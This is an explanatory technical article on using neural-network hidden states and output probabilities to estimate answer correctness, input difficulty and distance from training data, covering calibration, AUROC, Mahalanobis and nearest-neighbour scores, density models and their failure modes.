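# Hidden-layer activations as signals of model confidence, input difficulty and distance from training data

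## Hidden states, output probabilities and three questions about an input

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers produced by the previous one. Users normally see only the final output, such as a label or a word, sometimes with a probability attached. Researchers call the numbers in between hidden states, or activations. Since the late 2010s, they have tried to use hidden states to estimate whether the network's answer will be right, how hard the input is, and how far it lies from the network's training data. With good estimates, a system could use a model that is cheap to run for the inputs that model handles well, and send the others to a stronger model or a person. Output probabilities already give a rough estimate without extra computation, so much of the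 research is about how much hidden states improve on them.

### From an input to probabilities

A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, for example, receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these values, using weights (numbers fixed by training), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This produces a new list of numbers, and the second layer does the same kind of calculation on that list. The list each layer produces is called its hidden state, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

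A final layer turns the last hidden state into one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. If h stands for the last hidden state and W for a table of weights with one row per answer, the logits are ℓ = Wh (some networks also add a constant to each). The softmax function then makes probabilities of them:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 become the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

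A language model does this with text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The possible answers are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. One forward pass over a prompt, called prefill, yields probabilities for the first token of the reply. The model picks a token, appends it and runs again. Each token in the text has its own hidden state at each layer, so even a short exchange produces a very large number of activations.

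### Reading a signal and scoring it

Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier or regression that they train on those states while the network stays fixed. To build one that predicts errors, they run a few thousand questions through the model, store the hidden state for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit, for example, a logistic regression that predicts the marks from the hidden states. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard warning that a successful probe shows that the information is available in the hidden state, but not whether the network uses it.

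Accuracy is a poor measure of how good a probe's score is. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a detector that never reports an error is 95% accurate but useless. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore uses the AUROC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

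Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.8 are right. A model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If a model instead assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, it has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated.

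Chat models lean towards the second pattern. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 of them on multiple-choice questions. The highest output probability was consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, it was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In more accurate models, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones better, but it was no better calibrated. More recent work attributes the miscalibration to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this tuning, which raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part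 of the miscalibration to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes a blind guess the better policy.

A poorly calibrated score can still be good enough for choosing which answers to double-check, since that needs only a ranking and a threshold set on a little labelled data. But weighing the harm of a possible error against the effort of a check requires well-calibrated probabilities.

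### Confidence, difficulty and distance

Confidence here means the estimated probability that a given model's answer to a given input is correct. Difficulty is how hard the input is, either for people or for a particular model. Distance from training data is how unlike the training examples the input is. The three are often correlated, so a single score can appear to measure all of them, but they also diverge in ordinary cases.

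A familiar kind of problem can still be hard, such as multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one's head. Similarly, many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, so more than one label would be right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that networks are much less certain about these photographs than about others in ImageNet, even though both come from the same source as the training data. Output uncertainty separated the ambiguous photographs from pictures of objects outside the 1,000 classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

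An unfamiliar input can also be easy. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on small, artificially brightened photographs. The network classified 93.7% of the original test photographs correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. It still labelled one cat correctly at the strongest brightening. A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input would discard these correct answers. The network also mistook an unaltered photograph of a frog in the same test set for a ship, though a person would presumably have recognized the frog easily. The photograph's origin was not unusual, so its distance from the training data gives little warning of the error.

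Guérin and colleagues use these cases to distinguish the inputs a network gets right, which differ even between networks trained on the same data, from the inputs that come from the training distribution, which depend only on the data. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, make much the same point using the statistical distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (noise or ambiguity in the data, which no amount of training removes) and epistemic uncertainty (what the model could still learn). They argue that an unfamiliar input on which the model generalizes well should not count as epistemically uncertain, so a method's success at spotting unfamiliar inputs is not enough to show that it measures epistemic uncertainty. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most evaluations still test error prediction and the detection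 of unfamiliar inputs separately.

Confidence and difficulty are even easier to confuse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe tested across many questions can succeed by recognizing hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer. In the test set of *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 62.2% in one category of question, 33.3% in another and 19.5% in a third. If the categories were equally large, a probe that recognized only the category would reach an AUROC of about 0.70. Comparing several answers to the same question removes this shortcut. The same paper gives a reason to expect limits on what any probe can find. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, and the model need not represent whether it is correct.

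### What the outputs discard

A hidden state can contain information that the outputs omit. For example, a network that chooses between two classes might have a last hidden state with only two coordinates. The logit for class A is the first coordinate, and the logit for class B is the negative of the first coordinate. Neither logit depends on the second coordinate.

Two inputs with hidden states (2, 0) and (2, 50) both produce logits of 2 and −2, and so a probability of 98.2% for class A. If the second coordinate stayed between −1 and 1 for every training example, the first input lies among the training data and the second lies far from all of it. No method that uses only the logits or the probabilities can tell the two inputs apart.

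Real classifiers have many such unused directions. When a network has more hidden coordinates than classes, some changes to the hidden state don't affect any logit. These changes form the null space of the last layer. A standard image network with 512 coordinates in its last hidden state and 10 classes has at least 502 independent directions in this space. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) calls them blind spots. If the hidden state of an unfamiliar input differs from that of a training example only along these directions, any score computed from the logits is the same for both.

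The blind spots matter in practice only if unfamiliar inputs move along them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that some do. Wang and colleagues tested a score that depends only on how much of the hidden state lies in the null space, not on which class the network favours. On a network trained on ImageNet, this score separated ordinary photographs from close-up textures with an AUROC of 0.955, better than the methods they tested that use logits or probabilities. The score did worse on photographs of plants and animals, where the differences between similar classes carry more of the information. Wang and colleagues concluded that a detector should use hidden states and logits together.

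### Why the argument is weaker for language models

A language model has far more possible outputs than an image classifier, and usually more than it has hidden coordinates. According to the model configurations collected in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), Qwen3.5 4B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, while DeepSeek-V3 has 129,280 tokens and 7,168 numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that the logits of such a model lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the hidden state. The hidden state may have no directions that have no effect on the logits.

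The two-coordinate example changes if we add a third possible output, C, whose logit is the second coordinate divided by 100. The hidden state (2, 0) then gives logits of 2, −2 and 0, and class A has a probability of 0.87. The hidden state (2, 50) gives 2, −2 and 0.5, and class A has a probability of 0.81. Class A is still the preferred answer in both cases, but we can now calculate both coordinates from the full set of probabilities. The first coordinate is ½ ln(p_A/p_B), and the second is 100 × (ln(p_C/p_A) + the first coordinate).

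*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Subtracting one reference token's log probability from every other token's log probability cancels the softmax denominator, so each difference is a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates. With as many independent differences as there are coordinates, one can solve for the hidden state up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would take roughly 4,600 of its 100,277 token probabilities. Nazir and colleagues used about 100 tokens more than the minimum because some tokens have nearly redundant weights.

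The recovery is not quite complete, because language models typically normalize the last hidden state just before computing the logits, which removes the vector's original length. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how this places every state on the surface of a sphere. A probe on the normalized state would not have the original length either.

So for a language model the main loss of information comes later, when someone reduces a hundred thousand probabilities to one number, such as the largest. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured this kind of loss. They showed images of simple geometric objects to three models that handle both images and text, asked whether a certain object was present, and trained probes to recover other facts about the scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden layer identified the object's colour with 85% accuracy, compared with 12%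 for guessing. A probe on the logits for "yes" and "no" reached 14%, and a probe on roughly as many logits as the model has layers (about 30 to 40) reached 84%.

Predicting facts about the background required many more logits. A probe given 30 to 40 logits misjudged the number of other objects by 1.51 on average, not far below the 2.00 of a baseline that ignores the image. The error fell to 0.84 with fifteen times as many logits and was 0.60 with hidden states. When the researchers imitated a commercial service that reveals only the top 20 logits for each query, accuracy on colour dropped to between 37% and 48%. Users of such a service therefore get limited information from the outputs, even if the theorem holds for the full vocabulary.

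A network can also lose information before it computes the logits, because each layer computes its hidden state from earlier ones and can drop details. Postels and colleagues express this as a chain of inequalities in which the entropy of a deterministic network's hidden states (a measure of how much they vary with the input) can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. Details discarded halfway through are absent from both the last hidden state and the outputs, so only a probe on an earlier layer could find them.

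### Why more information need not help

The best possible rule for predicting a model's errors from its hidden states is at least as good as the best possible rule that uses only its output probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from the hidden states, so any rule that uses the probabilities can also be applied to the hidden states, with the softmax calculation as its first step. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can never improve how well an ideal predictor does with it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains the inequality in plain terms.

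The guarantee has two conditions that often fail in practice. First, the probe's input must include everything the network uses to compute the outputs. In a language model, the next-token probabilities also depend on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so a single middle-layer vector does not determine them. A probe on that vector could do worse than the output probabilities even with unlimited training data.

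The other condition, an ideal predictor, isn't met in practice because a real probe learns from a limited set of examples. With 2,560 hidden coordinates and 500 labelled answers, a linear probe can generally fit any assignment of labels perfectly, even a random one, so its success on those 500 answers is no evidence that it will work on new ones. Regularization (a penalty on large weights) reduces the problem without removing it. By contrast, the largest output probability is a single number and needs only a threshold. Much of the useful information in a hidden state may also be present in the outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found that adding hidden states to a strong set of other signals, including output probabilities and the text itself, raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another.

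Taken literally, the inequality would also make hidden states pointless, since the network computes them from the input and an ideal predictor could use the input alone. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) resolves this with the example of an encrypted message. Mathematically, the message contains all of the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. A network's hidden layers can similarly make information in the input usable by a small probe. The final layer may do this too, by condensing what matters into a few probabilities. Only experiments can show whether hidden states or output probabilities are more useful to a probe of a given size.

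### The maximum-probability baseline

Those experiments need a baseline, and researchers have mostly used the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, which treats a low maximum softmax probability as a warning. They tested it on predicting a classifier's errors and on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Some of their results follow.

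| What the score had to detect | AUROC | Average top probability on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misread handwritten digits | 0.97 | 86% |
| Misclassified photographs, 10 classes | 0.93 | 80% |
| Misclassified photographs, 100 classes | 0.87 | 66% |
| Random noise given to the digit classifier | 0.90 | 91% |
| Printed characters given to the digit classifier | 0.85 | 92% |
| Words from weblogs given to a tagger trained on newspaper text | 0.61 | 93% |

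The last column shows that the digit classifier is badly overconfident, since it assigns 91% to random noise. The AUROC on the same inputs was still 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but work surprisingly well for ranking. The score was only a little better than guessing on weblogs, which resemble newspapers much more than noise resembles digits. Results on inputs very unlike the training data can therefore overstate how well the method works on more similar inputs.

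It was not obvious why the baseline should register unfamiliar inputs at all, since nothing in ordinary training asks for it. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offered an explanation for image classifiers. Training tends to spread the classes' weight vectors evenly and to line up each class's hidden states with its own vector. Training also turns the network into a filter for the features that distinguish those classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so its hidden state tends to be short and to point in no class's direction. Both effects lower the top probability. With some simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues reduce this to one formula for K classes:

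top probability ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−r · (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here r is the length of the last hidden state and c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class vector, so c is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In a network trained on three kinds of digit, one typical digit had r = 9.8 and c = 0.64, for which the formula gives a probability of almost exactly 1. A picture of clothing had r = 1.5 and c = 0.25. The formula gives 0.61 for it, and the network's actual probability was 0.56.

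To check whether the arrangement of the class vectors matters, they froze the vectors in deliberately poor arrangements and trained the rest of the network as usual. Accuracy on digits stayed above 99%, but the AUROC for detecting clothing fell from about 0.99 to around 0.70.

Pearce and colleagues then examined where the score fails. They trained a network on each of five image sets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The best softmax-based score averaged an AUROC of 0.884, while a score based on how densely training examples fill the region around a hidden state averaged 0.926. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which can assign high probabilities far from any training data and low ones to familiar but ambiguous images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect AUROC of 1, to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images end up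 with the same last hidden state. This split assumes that their density estimate was close to the true density, and a better estimate would have changed it. As a rough figure for the effect in the two-coordinate example, moving from the outputs to the last hidden state recovered a little over a third of the shortfall.

Networks first trained on ImageNet showed almost no failures of either kind, and Pearce and colleagues thought pre-training was a promising remedy for overlap. But that comparison also used a different architecture and different image sets that are easy to tell apart, such as satellite pictures and flowers. Li, Lu and colleagues later ran a harder test, in which ImageNet photographs had to be distinguished from pictures of similar objects outside the labelled categories. They included a very large network with internet-scale pre-training. They trained a linear classifier on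 hidden states from both groups, which no real detector can do, and treated its result as a ceiling for any method that reads those states. Even for the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. Some unfamiliar pictures produce hidden states that lie among those of the training data, and measuring distance more carefully does not separate them.

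## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Hidden states are lists of numbers, so one can calculate the distance between any two of them. Euclidean (straight-line) distance treats all coordinates alike. This is often misleading because some coordinates vary widely among training examples and others hardly vary at all, so a difference of 3 can be routine in one coordinate and extraordinary in another. To correct for this, researchers have compared a new input with the average of each training class, with individual training examples, or with a statistical model of all the training hidden states.

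### The Mahalanobis distance

In 1936 the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis proposed a measure of distance that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. Lee and colleagues applied it to the hidden states of image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their method works on an already trained network and needs only that network's labelled training images.

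It begins with the average hidden state of each class. If f(x) is the last hidden state for input x, and class c has N_c training images, the class mean is

μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ f(x_i), summed over the images in class c

The next step measures how the training images scatter around the means of their own classes. A covariance matrix S records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together:

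S = (1/N) · Σ (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ, summed over all N images, each with the mean of its own class

All classes share this one matrix. With 512 coordinates it has more than 130,000 distinct entries, and a single class rarely has enough images to estimate that many reliably. For a new input, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The input's distance from the training data is the smallest of these values over all classes. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar.

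Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/9 = 1 and 3²/0.25 = 36. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, and the second is six standard deviations away.

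Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the hidden states of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and all classes have the same covariance, then the ideal classifier has the form of a softmax layer. A softmax layer can also do well on hidden states that are not Gaussian, so its success doesn't show that they are. But when Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, accuracy was about the same as with the network's own outputs.

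They also calculated a distance at each of several layers, using that layer's own means and covariance, and added the distances together with weights fitted by logistic regression. They then changed the input image very slightly, in the direction that reduces its distance to the nearest class, and measured the distance again. This usually helps because the distance tends to fall faster for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

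In Lee and colleagues' main example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) had to detect photographs of house numbers. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899, and the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer had 0.939. Combining layers raised this to 0.984, and adding the change to the input raised it to 0.991. Fitting the layer weights normally requires some examples of unfamiliar inputs, which may not be available in practice. They report that the method performs about as well when tuned on the training distribution alone.

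### Which directions matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the theoretical explanation. The hidden states of a softmax classifier tend to spread out from the origin in a different direction for each class, so the classes are unlikely to share a covariance. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they ranked the 512 independent directions in the last hidden layer by how much the training data varied along them. A classifier that used only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

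For detecting house numbers, the order was reversed. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.881 with the top nine directions and 0.941 with the other 503. Kamoi and Kobayashi also ignored the classes and measured the distance to a single overall mean, which gave an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the original method. The distance therefore seems to work in this test because house numbers produce unusual values in directions that the classifier barely uses, much like the blind spots in the previous section.

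This would also explain why distances and output probabilities complement each other. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the single-mean distance with ODIN, a refinement of the maximum-probability score. In one test, on a type of unfamiliar image they had not tuned the detector for, the AUROC was 0.682 for ODIN, 0.741 for the distance, and 0.863 for the combination.

When the unfamiliar images resemble the training data, the same low-variance directions can make them harder to detect. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and tried to detect CIFAR-10 images, which look similar but show other classes. The two sets had clearly different distances along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but about the same distances along the rest. There were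 so many of these remaining directions that they made up much of the total distance and obscured the difference, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole:

relative d_c(x) = d_c(x) − d_0(x)

d_0 is the squared Mahalanobis distance using one mean and one covariance matrix for all the training data, regardless of class. As before, the score uses the class with the smallest result.

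For example, suppose two equally common classes have means at (−6, 0) and (6, 0), and each has variances of 9 and 0.25 in the two coordinates. The combined training data then have a variance of 9 + 36 = 45 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. An input at (6, 3) has a squared distance of 36 from the nearer class mean and 36.8 from the overall mean, so its relative distance is −0.8. An input at the class mean, (6, 0), also has a relative distance of −0.8, because the subtraction cancels the second coordinate's contribution. An input halfway between the classes, at (0, 0), stands out with a relative distance of 4.

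The subtraction helps if the second coordinate is only noise, but it would hide an input that is unusual only in its second coordinate. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In a test with DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The advantage largely disappeared for most models pre-trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that don't distinguish between classes.

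### Nearest neighbours

A mean and a covariance describe a class poorly if its hidden states form several clusters or an irregular shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard statistical test on a classifier's hidden states and found that they were not Gaussian within each class. Their score makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every hidden state to length 1, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example:

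r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The CIFAR-10 experiments measured the distance to the 50th-nearest training example (k = 50), so an input counts as familiar only if at least 50 training examples are nearby, and a few odd training images make little difference. Hidden states are rescaled to unit length, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle. Two states 60 degrees apart, for example, are at a distance of 1.

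Sun and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on five sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.946 for nearest neighbours, 0.909 for the maximum probability and 0.865 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on house numbers (0.978 against 0.955), but worse on photographs of places (0.696 against 0.899). The nearest-neighbour method has to store a hidden state for every training example. In *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, Ramalho and Miranda (2019) needed 5 GB of memory for the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. Approximate search software takes only milliseconds to search such a collection, even with billions of entries.

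An older method uses the labels of the neighbours instead of their distances. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up the k nearest training examples at every layer and count how many of them do not belong to a proposed class j. They call this count the nonconformity:

α(x, j) = Σ (number of the k neighbours at a layer whose label is not j), summed over the layers

The method calculates the nonconformity of held-out examples with their true labels. The support for class j is the share of these examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as α(x, j), the nonconformity of input x with class j. The method predicts the class with the most support, and this support is called the credibility of the prediction.

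For example, taking five neighbours at each of three layers gives an image 15 neighbours. If 12 of them are sevens and three are ones, the nonconformity of "seven" is 3. If 30 of 200 held-out examples have a nonconformity of 3 or more, the credibility is 30/200, or 0.15. This is low because most ordinary sevens have neighbours that are almost all sevens.

Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, describe a test in which a network trained on handwritten digits received printed letters. Many letters had medium or high softmax probabilities, but all had low credibility. However, the credibility formula does not account for the distance to the neighbours, so an input very far from all the training data would still have high credibility if its nearest examples belonged to the same class at every layer.

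### Density models

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are both indirect ways of asking how densely the training data fill the region around a hidden state. Density models estimate this explicitly. They assign a probability density p(h) to each hidden state h, and the system flags inputs for which it is low. One common choice is a Gaussian mixture with one component per class:

p(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, S_c)

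Here π_c is the share of the training data in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with mean μ_c and covariance S_c. If all components have the same covariance, the log density of each is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the distance is a special case.

A normalizing flow is more flexible. It is a neural network that learns a reversible function g, which turns the hidden states into standard Gaussian noise. The density then follows from

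log p(h) = log N(g(h); 0, I) + log |det(∂g/∂h)|

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around h.

More flexible models have not been clearly better at detection. Ren and colleagues fitted flows to the hidden states of their CIFAR-100 network and reached an AUROC of 0.761, little more than the 0.749 of the plain Mahalanobis distance. Subtracting the log density of a second flow, fitted to all classes together, raised the AUROC to 0.783, but the simpler relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.810. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the hidden states of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced its covariances with the identity matrix, which ignores how the data vary. As the mixture's fit to the training data worsened, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

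They explain this with a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives the values −2 and 2 the same density, so a detector based on it scores them the same. But the value 2 is about seven times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one. Telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), and a density model of the training data estimates only the denominator.

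### Results on similar images and on current benchmarks

Distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images became a standard test because it is hard. The images have the same size and style, and many classes are closely related. By 2020 the best AUROC was about 0.85. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised it to 0.96 by applying the Mahalanobis distance to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The network was pre-trained on the roughly 21,000 categories of ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They also tried the task themselves as a rough estimate of human performance and scored 0.96.

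On the same transformer, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.92, so most of the improvement came from the better network and a smaller part from the distance. The CIFAR-10 images may also have been partly familiar to the network, because ImageNet-21k includes dogs, ships and aeroplanes. These objects were in its pre-training data, though not in its fine-tuning data. The result shows that a network can separate the classes of one task from other kinds of object it was trained on, which is easier than recognizing something entirely new.

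More recent comparisons use ImageNet classifiers and often report a stricter measure than the AUROC, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images pass. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports this measure for 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. Some of its averages follow.

| Score | Unfamiliar images that pass as familiar |
|---|---|
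| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM (hidden states and logits combined) | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance after rescaling to length 1 | 34.9% |

Nearest neighbours did worse here than the Mahalanobis distance, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But the ranking depends heavily on the network. For one ResNet-50 trained with a different objective, 95.5% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 47.0% with nearest neighbours.

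The last row of the table shows Müller and Hein's own method, which rescales every hidden state to length 1, as Sun and colleagues did, and then calculates the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis method assumes that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, and in a space with a thousand dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian nearly all have about the same length. The hidden states of many real networks vary much more in length, both within and between classes. In these networks, without rescaling, short hidden states had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was familiar, so unfamiliar images with short hidden states were mistaken for familiar ones.

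Plain black or single-coloured images are an extreme case, because they produce little activation. Müller and Hein tried 17 kinds of simple artificial image on three networks and counted a failure whenever more than 10% of the images of one kind passed. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds on the three networks respectively, and the rescaled version failed on none. Rescaling made little difference or slightly reduced performance in a few networks whose hidden states already had regular lengths. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that the method has no settings to tune.

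These are large improvements, but the error rates remain high. Even for the best of the 44 networks, about 18% of unfamiliar images passed.

### Why distance scores fail

Some failures come from the network rather than the distance measure. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the hidden states of dogs landed almost entirely among those of cats. Researchers call this overlap, described in the previous section, feature collapse. No score calculated from the hidden states can separate inputs that overlap in this way.

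One remedy is to train the network so that different inputs keep different hidden states, for example by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. Müller and Hein note that Gaussian mixtures have worked on small image datasets when the network is trained this way, but that attempts to use them on ordinary ImageNet networks without retraining have failed.

In other cases the hidden state does contain the difference, but the distance gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues tested this by using the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the most useful directions, which a real detector could not do. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. This fits the earlier results, in which low-variance directions helped detect images of house numbers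 but only added noise when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data.

The best layer for measuring an input's distance from the training data can depend on how the input differs from that data. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a network to recognize fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using only scans without medical devices. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect scans that showed a pacemaker. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer, where most researchers measure the distance, and 0.751 at the best point in the network. For a network trained only on men's scans, the AUROC for detecting women's scans was 0.556 at the last hidden layer and 0.722 at the best point, which was earlier in the network than the best point for pacemakers.

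Adding up the distances from all layers, as Lee and colleagues suggested, gave 0.645 for pacemakers. Leaving out the last hidden layer raised this to 0.714. When artificial marks were added to the scans, the layer weights that worked best for a grey square worsened detection of a white ring. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend several detectors at different depths, each with its own threshold. When they looked for pacemakers and women's scans together, this approach reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar scans) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for a single weighted sum. However, they chose the thresholds using these same two kinds of scan, so the figure is an upper bound for unanticipated anomalies.

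Someone trying to deceive the detector can do much more damage. Lee and colleagues had reported that the Mahalanobis distance was good at spotting adversarial images, which have tiny changes designed to make a network misclassify them, but those changes targeted only the classifier. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, targeted the distance itself, using the vision transformers that had done so well at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, reduced the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.413. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered images tended to score as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC fell less for the relative Mahalanobis distance, from 0.971 to 0.718, and more for the maximum probability, from 0.943 to 0.275.

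It is less clear how vulnerable Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is, since an attacker has to mislead it at every layer. Papernot and Frosst describe an attack that does this by making an image's activations resemble those of another class from the first hidden layer onwards, but many of the resulting images looked ambiguous to people too. Sitawarin and Wagner later claimed to have broken the method, but Papernot and Frosst dispute this, arguing that the altered images still had low credibility.

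### The objection that distance answers the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause, which better formulas cannot remove. A distance score measures whether an input produces hidden states unlike those of the training examples, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier is trained only to tell the known classes apart, so its training does not encourage features that show whether an input comes from a different source. Ordinary training also does not guarantee that distances between hidden states have a particular meaning, unlike the training of some latent world models.

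They considered several ways around the problem. One is to train the network to make uncertain predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of their tests, but it also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the known classes, which the network should ideally still recognize. Another is to add an extra class for everything unfamiliar. They trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but often failed to assign hamsters and mice to it, which are more like porcupines.

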